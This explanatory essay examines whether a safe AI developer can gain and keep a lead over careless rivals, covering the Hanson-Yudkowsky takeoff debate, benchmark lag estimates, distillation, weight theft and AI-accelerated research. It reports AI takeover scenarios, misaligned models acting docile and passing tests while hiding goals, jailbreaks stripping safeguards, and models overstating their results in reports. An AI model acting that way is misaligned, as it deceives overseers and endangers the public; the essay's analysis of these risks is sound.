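# Whether Safe AI Can Get, Use and Keep a Head Start over Unsafe AI

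## Why the order of arrival might matter

A lead, or head start, in artificial intelligence (AI) is how much earlier, in calendar time, one developer reaches a given capability than a named rival. Some AI researchers think a lead matters more in AI than in most industries, where it usually affects little beyond market share. If the first very powerful AI system is safe, its makers may have time to protect the world before somebody builds a dangerous one, but they may not if a dangerous system comes first or only a few weeks later.

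"Very powerful" has no agreed threshold. *The Problem*, a 2025 statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, focuses on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. The threshold could be lower. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a Cold Takes blog essay, argues that AI systems of roughly human ability could come to outnumber people and command more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated. For the order of arrival to matter, a system need only be able to do harm on a scale that nobody could contain or reverse.

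An AI system is aligned if it reliably tries to do what its developers or users intend, and misaligned if it does not. Those intentions may be bad, so a system that faithfully serves a would-be dictator is still aligned. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, therefore lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by misaligned AI. The hopeful scenario requires both that an aligned system arrives first and that people with acceptable intentions control it.

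Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and estimates of its length range from days to decades. The idea that it might be short goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that Good proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then find further improvements, and would quickly leave human intelligence far behind. This process is now called recursive self-improvement. People use AI models to build better AI models, which may then do the same. A six-month lead could be decisive if takeoff lasts thirty days, but it matters little if takeoff lasts thirty years.

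### The first-mover effect

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) described a possible "first-mover effect" in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes. Under this effect, the future of intelligent life from Earth would depend primarily on the makeup of whichever mind first crosses some key threshold of intelligence, which might be the point at which self-improvement becomes self-sustaining. He cited humans as a precedent, since chimpanzees are very close to us in evolutionary terms, yet we ended up with all the technology because we got there slightly earlier.

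To repeat this, an AI would have to act fast in the physical world as well as think fast. Yudkowsky called the means of doing so "rapid infrastructure". His main example was molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom and can copy itself. He sketched how an AI that could predict how proteins fold might obtain such machinery in about a week, though he said this was just one scenario he had thought of. Once the AI had the machinery, events would move at the AI's speed and people would have no time to respond.

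A first-mover effect changes what kind of plan can work. If no single careless project can do global damage, it is enough for most developers to build safe systems. They can learn from one another's successes while the law penalises the rest. Under a first-mover effect, only one group has to succeed, but it must do so on its first try and before anyone builds to a lower standard. Yudkowsky also described a hopeless case, in which safe systems can neither defeat unsafe ones nor prevent people from building them. Every developer would then have to build safe systems for ever, and he compared the eventual failure to the ace of clubs turning up as cards are dealt from a deck.

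In that last case, being first protects people only if the first system, or the people who hold it, can stop later systems or withstand them. Yudkowsky applied this point to AI that its designers deliberately cap at a fixed level of ability. If capped systems can't prevent uncapped ones, they don't change the outcome, however safe they are.

He said he had no calculation showing that sharp jumps in intelligence would happen, but he thought they were likely. He argued for preparing for them anyway, because plans made for slow growth would fail catastrophically if a first-mover effect turned out to be real, while technical work done for the harder case would still be useful if it did not.

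Six years later, in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the winning position its standard name, a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, since domination may require being safe from every present and future attack. A careless latecomer might therefore be far too weak to rule anything but still strong enough to cause a catastrophe, so a leader would still need to guard against rivals that cannot dominate.

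### Hanson's case against a runaway leader

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project would pull so far ahead. He and Yudkowsky debated this in blog posts in late 2008, which MIRI later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff.

Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, that keeps its best inventions to itself and uses each generation of tools to build the next, until it can undercut most industries. He compared it with the nearest real attempt, by Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. By Hanson's account, the team had the right insights years before others, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and displaced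 nobody. Hanson's explanation was that effective tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

He also listed conditions that affect the gap between the best competitor and the rest. It widens when quality depends on a few crucial design choices and when past wins make future wins easier. It narrows when competitors buy inputs from one another, share standards, or can see and copy what the leader is doing. He pointed to such leaks in answering the chimpanzee example too. In a comment quoted in *How is this not a surface analogy?*, one of the 2008 posts, he observed that useful genes could not cross from proto-humans to chimpanzees, so the innovation could spread only as humans spread. Among humans, imitation and communication have limited how much the first innovator can gain. He asked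 what would stop AI innovations from leaking in the same way.

Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought this explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not.

Most of the dispute is about relative speeds. Hanson said the hardest part of Yudkowsky's view to believe was a growth rate so high that the whole process would finish within one team's lead over another and before others could react. If two teams follow the same growth curve, with one L months behind, and capability doubles every T months, the leader is always 2^(L/T) times as capable as the follower. With a six-month lead and a doubling time of one year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable, which is a good product advantage and little more. With the same lead, it is 64 times as capable if the doubling time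 is one month, and about 67 million times as capable if it is one week.

Hanson estimated that a single AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or some sixty doublings, to go from unimportant to world-conquering. Doing that in a week would require one doubling about every three hours, far faster than growth economists or most AI researchers would predict. Yudkowsky replied that he did not hold that view in that form. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, and then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it had nanotechnology. He also said his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. This was a real concession, because a two-year takeoff gives other people a chance to act. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a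 project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard-of, so they were now debating whether a laboratory can keep a secret rather than the nature of intelligence.

Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that if a fast takeoff were coming and nobody could prevent other projects from trying, the only reasonable strategy would be to build a friendly AI first. But he feared what would happen if people believed in that scenario too readily. A "total tech war", in his phrase, exists as soon as a substantial group thinks it does, because each side then refuses to share or trade. Yudkowsky replied by distinguishing three kinds of technological landscape. On a smooth one, nobody wins outright. On a steeper one, a participant can pull ahead if others do not share technology. On one with cliffs, a single discovery can give somebody the option of taking over despite earlier sharing. He said that expectations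 of a winner-take-all contest can be self-fulfilling only on the second kind, and he thought AI had cliffs. Hanson replied that he had not yet seen the argument for that.

Neither of them settled the matter. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) returned to how much further progress each improvement in intelligence produces, and treated this as a set of open problems. The field has looked more like the one Hanson described, with several competitors, than like a lone project in a basement. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Leads tend to be short in crowded fields, but growth can still be fast, which makes even a short lead valuable.

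### How a dangerous system could arrive

The simplest way to lose the benefit of being first is for a careless rival to catch up. A careless rival is a developer that would build a dangerous system without enough safety work, whatever its intentions. Yudkowsky remarked during the debate that good intentions are "not only common, they're cheap".

A dangerous system could also come from the leader's own work. If thieves copy the trained model or the leader publishes it, whoever has it could remove its safeguards or train it further for another purpose. This rival could be far less skilled than the leader. A developer two years ahead in research has no lead over someone who has just stolen its model and has the computers to run it.

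The leader's supposedly safe system might itself be misaligned. MIRI argues that this is likely with current methods, because developers train AI systems by rewarding outward behaviour and have no reliable way to install a particular goal or check that it is there. An AI can act docile merely because it is convenient. Developers normally fix faults by letting systems fail and trying again, but MIRI argues that some faults will show up only in a system too powerful to be allowed to fail. Its research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively. That figure is a judgement, and a reader who rejects it can still accept the narrower point that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about a system that can recognise a test.

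A lead helps against careless rivals because it gives the leader time before they arrive. It also helps against copying, though less directly, because a developer that is well ahead can delay releasing a model and spend months on security. If the leader's own system is misaligned, a lead helps only to the extent that people use the time to check the system. The lead may even do harm, because a team that sees the race as careful people against careless ones will naturally count itself among the careful and treat any delay as helping the other side.

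### The lead budget

Whether a lead is long enough depends on two other durations. Safety time, S, is the extra time a leader spends making its own system safe, beyond what building it alone would take. Protection time, P, is the time needed to turn a safe system into lasting protection against later unsafe ones. If L is the lead over the nearest careless rival, the lead suffices only if

L ≥ S + P

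This is bookkeeping and not an empirical finding, but it keeps apart quantities that arguments about AI races often run together.

A careful developer could have a six-month lead and still finish its defences too late. If it needs three months for safety work and then four months to put protection in place, the rival's dangerous system will be running for a month before the defences against it are finished.

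The leader could close the gap by lengthening L to seven months, for instance through better security or an agreement under which the rival slows down. It could cut S to two months by doing more of the safety research before the powerful system exists, since S counts only delay and work done alongside development causes none. Or it could cut P to three months by preparing defences and negotiating with governments in advance. These remedies can conflict. Secrecy may lengthen L, but it also increases S by shutting out independent researchers who might have found a flaw quickly. Skipping tests makes S look smaller but leaves the leader with an unsafe system of its own.

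The sum is slightly too strict, because some protective work might begin before the safety work is complete, which would save time. It matters more which rival is used to measure L. If the developer in second place is three months behind but careful, and a careless one is six months behind, L is six months. If the careful developer panics and starts cutting corners, L immediately falls to three months, even though nobody's technology has changed.

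A very fast takeoff might shrink P, since a leader whose system is millions of times as capable as its rival's could presumably build defences quickly. But it would not increase L, and it would leave people less time to examine each new system before the next one replaces it. A mistake in S would therefore be hardest to catch when a lead would be most decisive.

Nobody can know S in advance. Suppose L is seven months and P is four, which leaves three months for safety, and S is equally likely to be one, three or five months. The average S fits the time available, but the plan still fails one time in three. Real developers face a harder problem because they do not know the probabilities and cannot be sure when the safety work is finished. A team can complete its tests, find nothing wrong and declare the work done when the system has only learned to pass the tests.

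## How large leads are today and how they are lost

Researchers infer the size of a lead from test scores because nobody can observe it directly. They take a score the follower has just reached, find when the leader first had a model that scored at least as high, and count the time between the two dates.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag. Anyone can download and run these models' trained parameters (the weights). The paper uses the Progress Index, which scores old and new models on one scale and is produced by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored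 323 and was 177 days behind.

The gap depends on the end date used. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. But Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), so the company was only 52 days behind Anthropic.

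All these counts measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, but a leader planning its safety work needs to know when the follower will reach the leader's newest level. On 3 December the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and no open-weight model had reached that score. The past lag predicts the coming wait only if both sides keep improving at their past rates.

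### Why the count misleads

Developers can train for the public tests they know reviewers will look at, and they can choose which results to publish. The results that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its V4 Pro model put it about two months behind American models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and some of them were not public.

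CAISI's method comes from the statistics of school exams. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then finds when American models first reached the trailing model's ability. On its scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which means GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that the DeepSeek model has an even chance of solving. The gap is much smaller on well-known public tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 78% and 44%.

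*How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models roughly four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones, whose questions are secret. Part of the difference could arise because the private tests may measure other skills, but the longer lag on private tests is still a good reason to distrust the smaller estimate.

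Tests also stop showing who is ahead once every model scores near the top, and a gap may reappear as soon as somebody writes a harder test. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared models on the benchmarks of their own period, setting each period's best result to 100. On the early set, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and the open model Llama-2-70B scored 39.9. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5.

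Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the measured lead may differ from the true one. If the leader holds a model back for *a* months before release and the follower for *b* months, the true lead is the measured lead plus *a* − *b*. For example, if the measured lead is three months, the leader waits four months and the follower waits one, the true lead is six months. Nobody outside the companies knows how long they wait, but the leader's wait is not zero. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a November newsletter on the leading companies, describes insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI who fear what their own unreleased models can do.

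A single overall score also doesn't show when different companies lead in different skills. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index and publishes versions for particular fields. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

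The lag can vary widely between skills, even within one field. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from another Chinese company, Z.ai, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws but trailed both at turning flaws into working attacks. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an earlier top open model, was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when its weights came out. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) nevertheless found it significantly below the newest leading models on cyber tasks. Estimating how long the world has before a particular danger spreads therefore requires knowing the lag for the skill behind that danger.

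### The gaps in late 2026

The top American companies are weeks apart. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied at the top of Epoch's general index with 169. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1. Google released Argon to the public on 13 October, six weeks after Fable 5.1 came out, so by the usual count Google was six weeks behind Anthropic. Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). By 26 November, Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at 174, according to Parekh.

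Estimates of how far China is behind the United States in AI come mostly from open-weight models, because China's best models have usually been open-weight. Some estimates, such as Epoch AI's running average and CAISI's (2026) assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, cover general ability. Others cover only cybersecurity, including *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI.

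| Source and date | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five fields | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and closed models, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models | about 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
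| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, general | about 3 months |

These numbers come from different tests and models, so they don't form a trend. In AISI's own series, the cyber gap was between six and ten months through most of 2025, and then shrank. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held since July. Kimi matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one.

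Barry's figure is based on GLM-5.3's rank on Epoch's cyber index. The model scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores come from only a few tests. By October the top closed models had reached 171.

The best Chinese models are probably three to eight months behind the best public American ones, with the lower estimates coming from public tests. Among open-weight models, China is ahead of the United States, by about three months according to Raschka's count.

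### How rivals catch up

Hanson asked in 2008 what would stop AI innovations from leaking to competitors. Many do leak, and how much safety work leaks with the capability depends on the route.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower opens accounts with the leader's service, sends it a large number of questions and tasks, and trains its own model on the answers. This lets it skip much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. The leader's terms usually forbid distillation, so a company doing it on a large scale has to hide it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, describes Chinese laboratories creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill models.

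On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

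Moonshot replied that Kimi K3's progress came from original design. The Chinese commentator She Zongming defended this claim in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), citing Moonshot's new optimiser and its changes to the network's attention mechanism, none of which a company could obtain by copying another model's answers. She Zongming also pointed out that K3.1 Pro improved on K3 after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation.

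This is evidence against the idea that Chinese progress comes only from distillation, but it doesn't show that distillation contributes little. A company can invent a better architecture and still train it on another model's answers, including some it may have collected before defences against distillation were in place. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did much worse on difficult cyber tasks than its general scores would predict, since a model that learned mainly from examples of easier work would be expected to struggle with harder tasks.

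A follower can distill only a model it can query, so a leader can prevent its best model from being copied this way by keeping it private until release. Distillation also transfers safety poorly. The leader's refusals are among the outputs, but the follower can leave them out of the training data, and it never receives the leader's tests or its systems for catching misuse. Anthropic cites a CAISI finding that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, compared with 8% for American reference models. The comparison doesn't establish how DeepSeek trained the model, but it shows that a capable model can have weak safeguards.

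Theft of the weights is much more drastic. A model is a file that can fit on a single hard disk. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), which comes to 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. A thief needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than it took to train it. Since a thief has every reason to keep quiet, the lag in public test scores won't show that the victim has lost its lead.

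A stolen model keeps the habits that the leader trained into it, including its refusals, at least until the thief retrains it. The thief doesn't get the systems around the model on the leader's own servers, such as monitoring and the ability to ban an account. If the leader has documented a dangerous flaw in the model but the thief didn't take the document, the thief will get the flawed model without that warning.

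Published research spreads more slowly. A paper can save a follower months of failed experiments merely by showing that a method works, although the follower still needs the chips and the skill to repeat it. Safety research can spread this way as easily as capability research if developers publish it. In the lead budget, a paper on a better training method shortens L, while a paper on a better way to test for hidden goals may shorten S for everybody, including a rival who would otherwise have skipped the test because it was too expensive to develop.

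People who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which approaches failed, what the next model will look like and how much a training run cost. An employer can forbid them to take documents, but they will still remember what they learned. How much safety knowledge they take depends on who leaves. A rival hiring for speed will tend to recruit people who know how to train large models, and may gain little of what the people who test those models know.

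Chips give a follower no new knowledge, but they let it use what it already has, most obviously for training but also for safety testing if it chooses. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and Anthropic describes two ways around the restriction. One is smuggling. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, points to trade data suggesting that another $3 billion of chips went through Malaysia. The other is renting chips abroad, because American law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

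The last route is open release, where a developer makes its model's weights public. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Only selected partners could use it, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had similar abilities. Z.ai at first gave access only to security partners, but it had made the weights public by mid-September. In the Anthropic team's tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch AI then had the model build working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

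Users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, so Moonshot tried to make the model itself less capable of harm. According to Maier, it measured how well K3.1 Pro could write working exploits and deliberately reduced that ability before publishing the weights. Stripping the safeguards doesn't restore the lost ability, though users could try to train it back in. The model evidently kept much of its hacking ability, since AISI found that it performed as well as Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks.

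Once a model is free to download, the careless rival with the shortest lag may be anyone who can afford to run it, at least for harms the model can already cause.

### Whether closing the leaks would give America two years

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States and its allies could extend a lead of several months to 12–24 months by 2028. In its favourable scenario, China does not match a 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030. To get there, Anthropic wants governments to stop chip smuggling, extend export controls to rented chips, tighten controls on chipmaking machines, and act against distillation. It also wants them to promote American AI abroad.

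The argument depends on computing power. A company with more chips can train larger models and run more experiments, which lead to better training methods that get more out of each chip. Anthropic expects this loop to speed up as AI models take over some of the research. It cites an analysis of company plans in which the Chinese firm Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that, with stricter controls, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. The ratio is already roughly seven to one, based on Bogaart and colleagues' report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

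Anthropic doesn't say how it converts these ratios into months, but a rough calculation shows what is involved. Suppose capability depends on computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, both countries know the same methods, and the product grows *g*-fold each year. A country with *k* times less computing power is then ln *k* / ln *g* years behind. Epoch AI finds that the amount of new computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If only hardware improved, an 11-fold disadvantage would put China about 31 months behind. If better methods added another threefold a year, *g* would be 7.5 and the lag would fall to about 14 months.

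So a lead of 12 to 24 months is a reasonable order of magnitude on these assumptions. The formula also implies that a given advantage in chips gives a shorter lead when the whole field moves faster, so a burst of progress would shorten the lead even if the export controls worked perfectly.

Applied to today's ratio of seven to one, the same formula predicts a lag of about 12 months with the faster growth rate and 26 with the slower one, but the measured gap is three to eight months. Anthropic attributes the difference to smuggling, rented chips and distillation, and it can cite Chinese executives who call the chip shortage their main constraint. But national totals may be the wrong comparison. Much of America's computing power serves customers, and several competing companies share the rest. China could have far less computing power in total and still gather enough chips in one place to train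 one excellent model.

In *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, published in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert finds it surprising that the best closed models haven't pulled further ahead of open ones, given how much more computing power their makers have. But he thinks closed models are more robust than open models with similar scores, so their lead may be larger than benchmarks show.

If Anthropic is right that distillation keeps the gap small, stronger defences should have widened it. By Raschka's count, the gap for Kimi models instead narrowed, from 95 days when K3's weights came out in July to 64 days for K3.1 Pro in November. This is only weak evidence against Anthropic's explanation, because it comes from one pair of releases and Moonshot may still have been using answers it had gathered earlier.

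Another objection is that scarcity leads Chinese companies to find more efficient methods and pushes China to build its own chip industry. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which is consistent with the claim about efficiency. Anthropic replies that efficient methods multiply the effect of computing power but can't replace it, and that discovering them also takes a lot of computing power. Its evidence on China's chip industry is the Huawei forecast, which leaves out both China's other chipmakers and the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves.

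Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it sells access to closed models. By Willison's comparison, Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Parekh puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $895 billion, which it will have to earn back from customers who could choose a cheaper model. The chip figures come from outside analysts, and others can check them. The lead of 12 to 24 months is Anthropic's own judgement, and the company says only that such a lead "may be possible".

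Its proposals also don't address other ways of losing a lead, such as stolen weights, published research and staff moves, and they wouldn't stop an American company from publishing a model, as Amazon did with Ergo on 1 December. They also wouldn't change the gaps between American companies. If America were two years ahead of China, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could still be within six weeks of one another, and a careful company among them would then have a lead of at most six weeks over a careless one.

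## How AI that does AI research changes a lead

A three-month lead is a larger gap in capability when AI is improving faster. If capability doubles every T months, a leader L months ahead is 2^(L/T) times as capable as the follower. A leader three months ahead is therefore 1.19 times as capable if capability doubles once a year, 2 times if it doubles every three months, and 8 times if it doubles every month.

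"Capability" in this formula has to be a quantity that can double. Researchers often use effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the developer's methods. A model with eight times the effective compute isn't necessarily eight times as useful or dangerous, and nobody has a reliable way to convert effective compute into usefulness or danger.

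The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but AI that helps to build better AI could shorten it. A simple equation for this is

dx/dt = x^(1+a)

where x is capability. When a is zero, growth is exponential and the doubling time never changes. When a is positive, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve turns vertical at a finite date. If the leader is τ months from that date, it is ((τ + L)/τ)^(1/a) times as capable as a follower L months behind. With a at 0.5 and a three-month lead, the leader is about 1.6 times as capable with a year to go, 4 times with three months to go, and 16 times with one month to go. The ratio grows without limit, yet the gap in time is still three months.

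No real system becomes infinitely capable, so growth must slow at some point. If both developers face the same ceiling, the follower reaches it three months after the leader, and the ratio of their capabilities falls back to one. The leader's enormous advantage lasts only about as long as its lead in time, unless it uses the advantage to hold the follower back.

### What drives the loop and what slows it

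In recursive self-improvement, AI models help find better training methods, those methods produce more capable models from the same chips, and the new models do more research. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each improvement usually takes more work than the last.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly research gets harder. Let r be the number of times the efficiency of AI methods doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and the amount it does each month is proportional to its efficiency. Then a = 1 − 1/r in the equation above, so the loop speeds up if r is greater than 1 and fades if r is less than 1.

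If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. If the first took twelve months, all the later ones would fit into the following 29 months. If r is a half and the first doubling again takes twelve months, the second takes two years and the third takes four, so a fixed lead in time gives the leader a shrinking advantage.

A loop that speeds up without extra chips is called a software-only intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has a toy model of one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, that his model predicts superintelligence in about a year if such an explosion occurs. The model does not predict whether one will occur.

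A shortage of computing power could keep the loop from speeding up, because researchers have to test their ideas. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Research output is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power, so nine times as much labour on the same chips gives only three times as much output. With a fixed stock of chips, r would have to be greater than 2 for the loop to speed up. The real requirement is probably a little lower, because better methods also reduce the computing power that experiments need.

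Experiments also take time. Suppose half the time in a research project is spent waiting for training runs to finish. If AI does everything else ten times faster, the project still takes 55% as long as before, and even if AI did everything else instantly, it would take half as long. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but the laboratory still has to wait for one experiment to finish before it can use the result to design the next.

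The most promising way around both limits is to choose better experiments, a skill researchers call research taste. A laboratory that needs half as many attempts to find a good method saves chips and waiting time. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a fast takeoff, claims that without better research taste, progress would run into sharply diminishing returns because of limited hardware and delays. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure this skill, quotes that claim.

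### How good AI is at research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they write code. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. The first model then decides what to try next. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip or five days have passed.

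The eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with relevant research experience to work under the same conditions, with at least two people on each task. They used the best human attempt at each task as the standard of comparison.

Each model's compute multiplier compares the chip time a human expert needed to reach a certain result with the chip time the model needed. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

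Each run has only one chip and performs one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 halves the time it takes to get the same result. This is more useful than twice as many chips, because it also shortens the wait between experiments.

But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how long the models took, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no acceleration. The recent acceleration is therefore in how quickly models reach a good result.

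Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. This raised the model's probability that improving taste alone would sustain an intelligence explosion from 51% to 88%, and moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive. The tasks were easy to check and gave quick feedback, and the trend since December covers less than a year. Research on very large models gives slower feedback, so the same taste might save less time there.

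A harder test is whether AI can come up with a new method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave models a research problem that people had recently solved with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models had not seen the paper on this technique, but they could spend thousands of dollars on experiments to find a method that worked equally well. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models overstated their results in their own reports.

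This is only one technique, and another might have scored better. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* still tests something that *TasteVal* doesn't, because its models had to find the central idea as well as tune an approach. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two more attempts, in which agents worked on questions from human research that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

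More AI labour doesn't automatically produce better ideas either. *rTaste* (2026) asked agents to read a recent paper and propose five cheap experiments based on it. On average, a team of agents did not propose measurably better experiments than a single agent using the same model. The paper also cites a risk assessment of four leading laboratories, which found no sign of agents setting research priorities or budgets at any of them. For now, people still choose the direction of research, and AI speeds up the work that follows.

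### How much faster one laboratory is moving

AI can speed up a laboratory a great deal without replacing its researchers. The most direct evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a METR team studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October, examining data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

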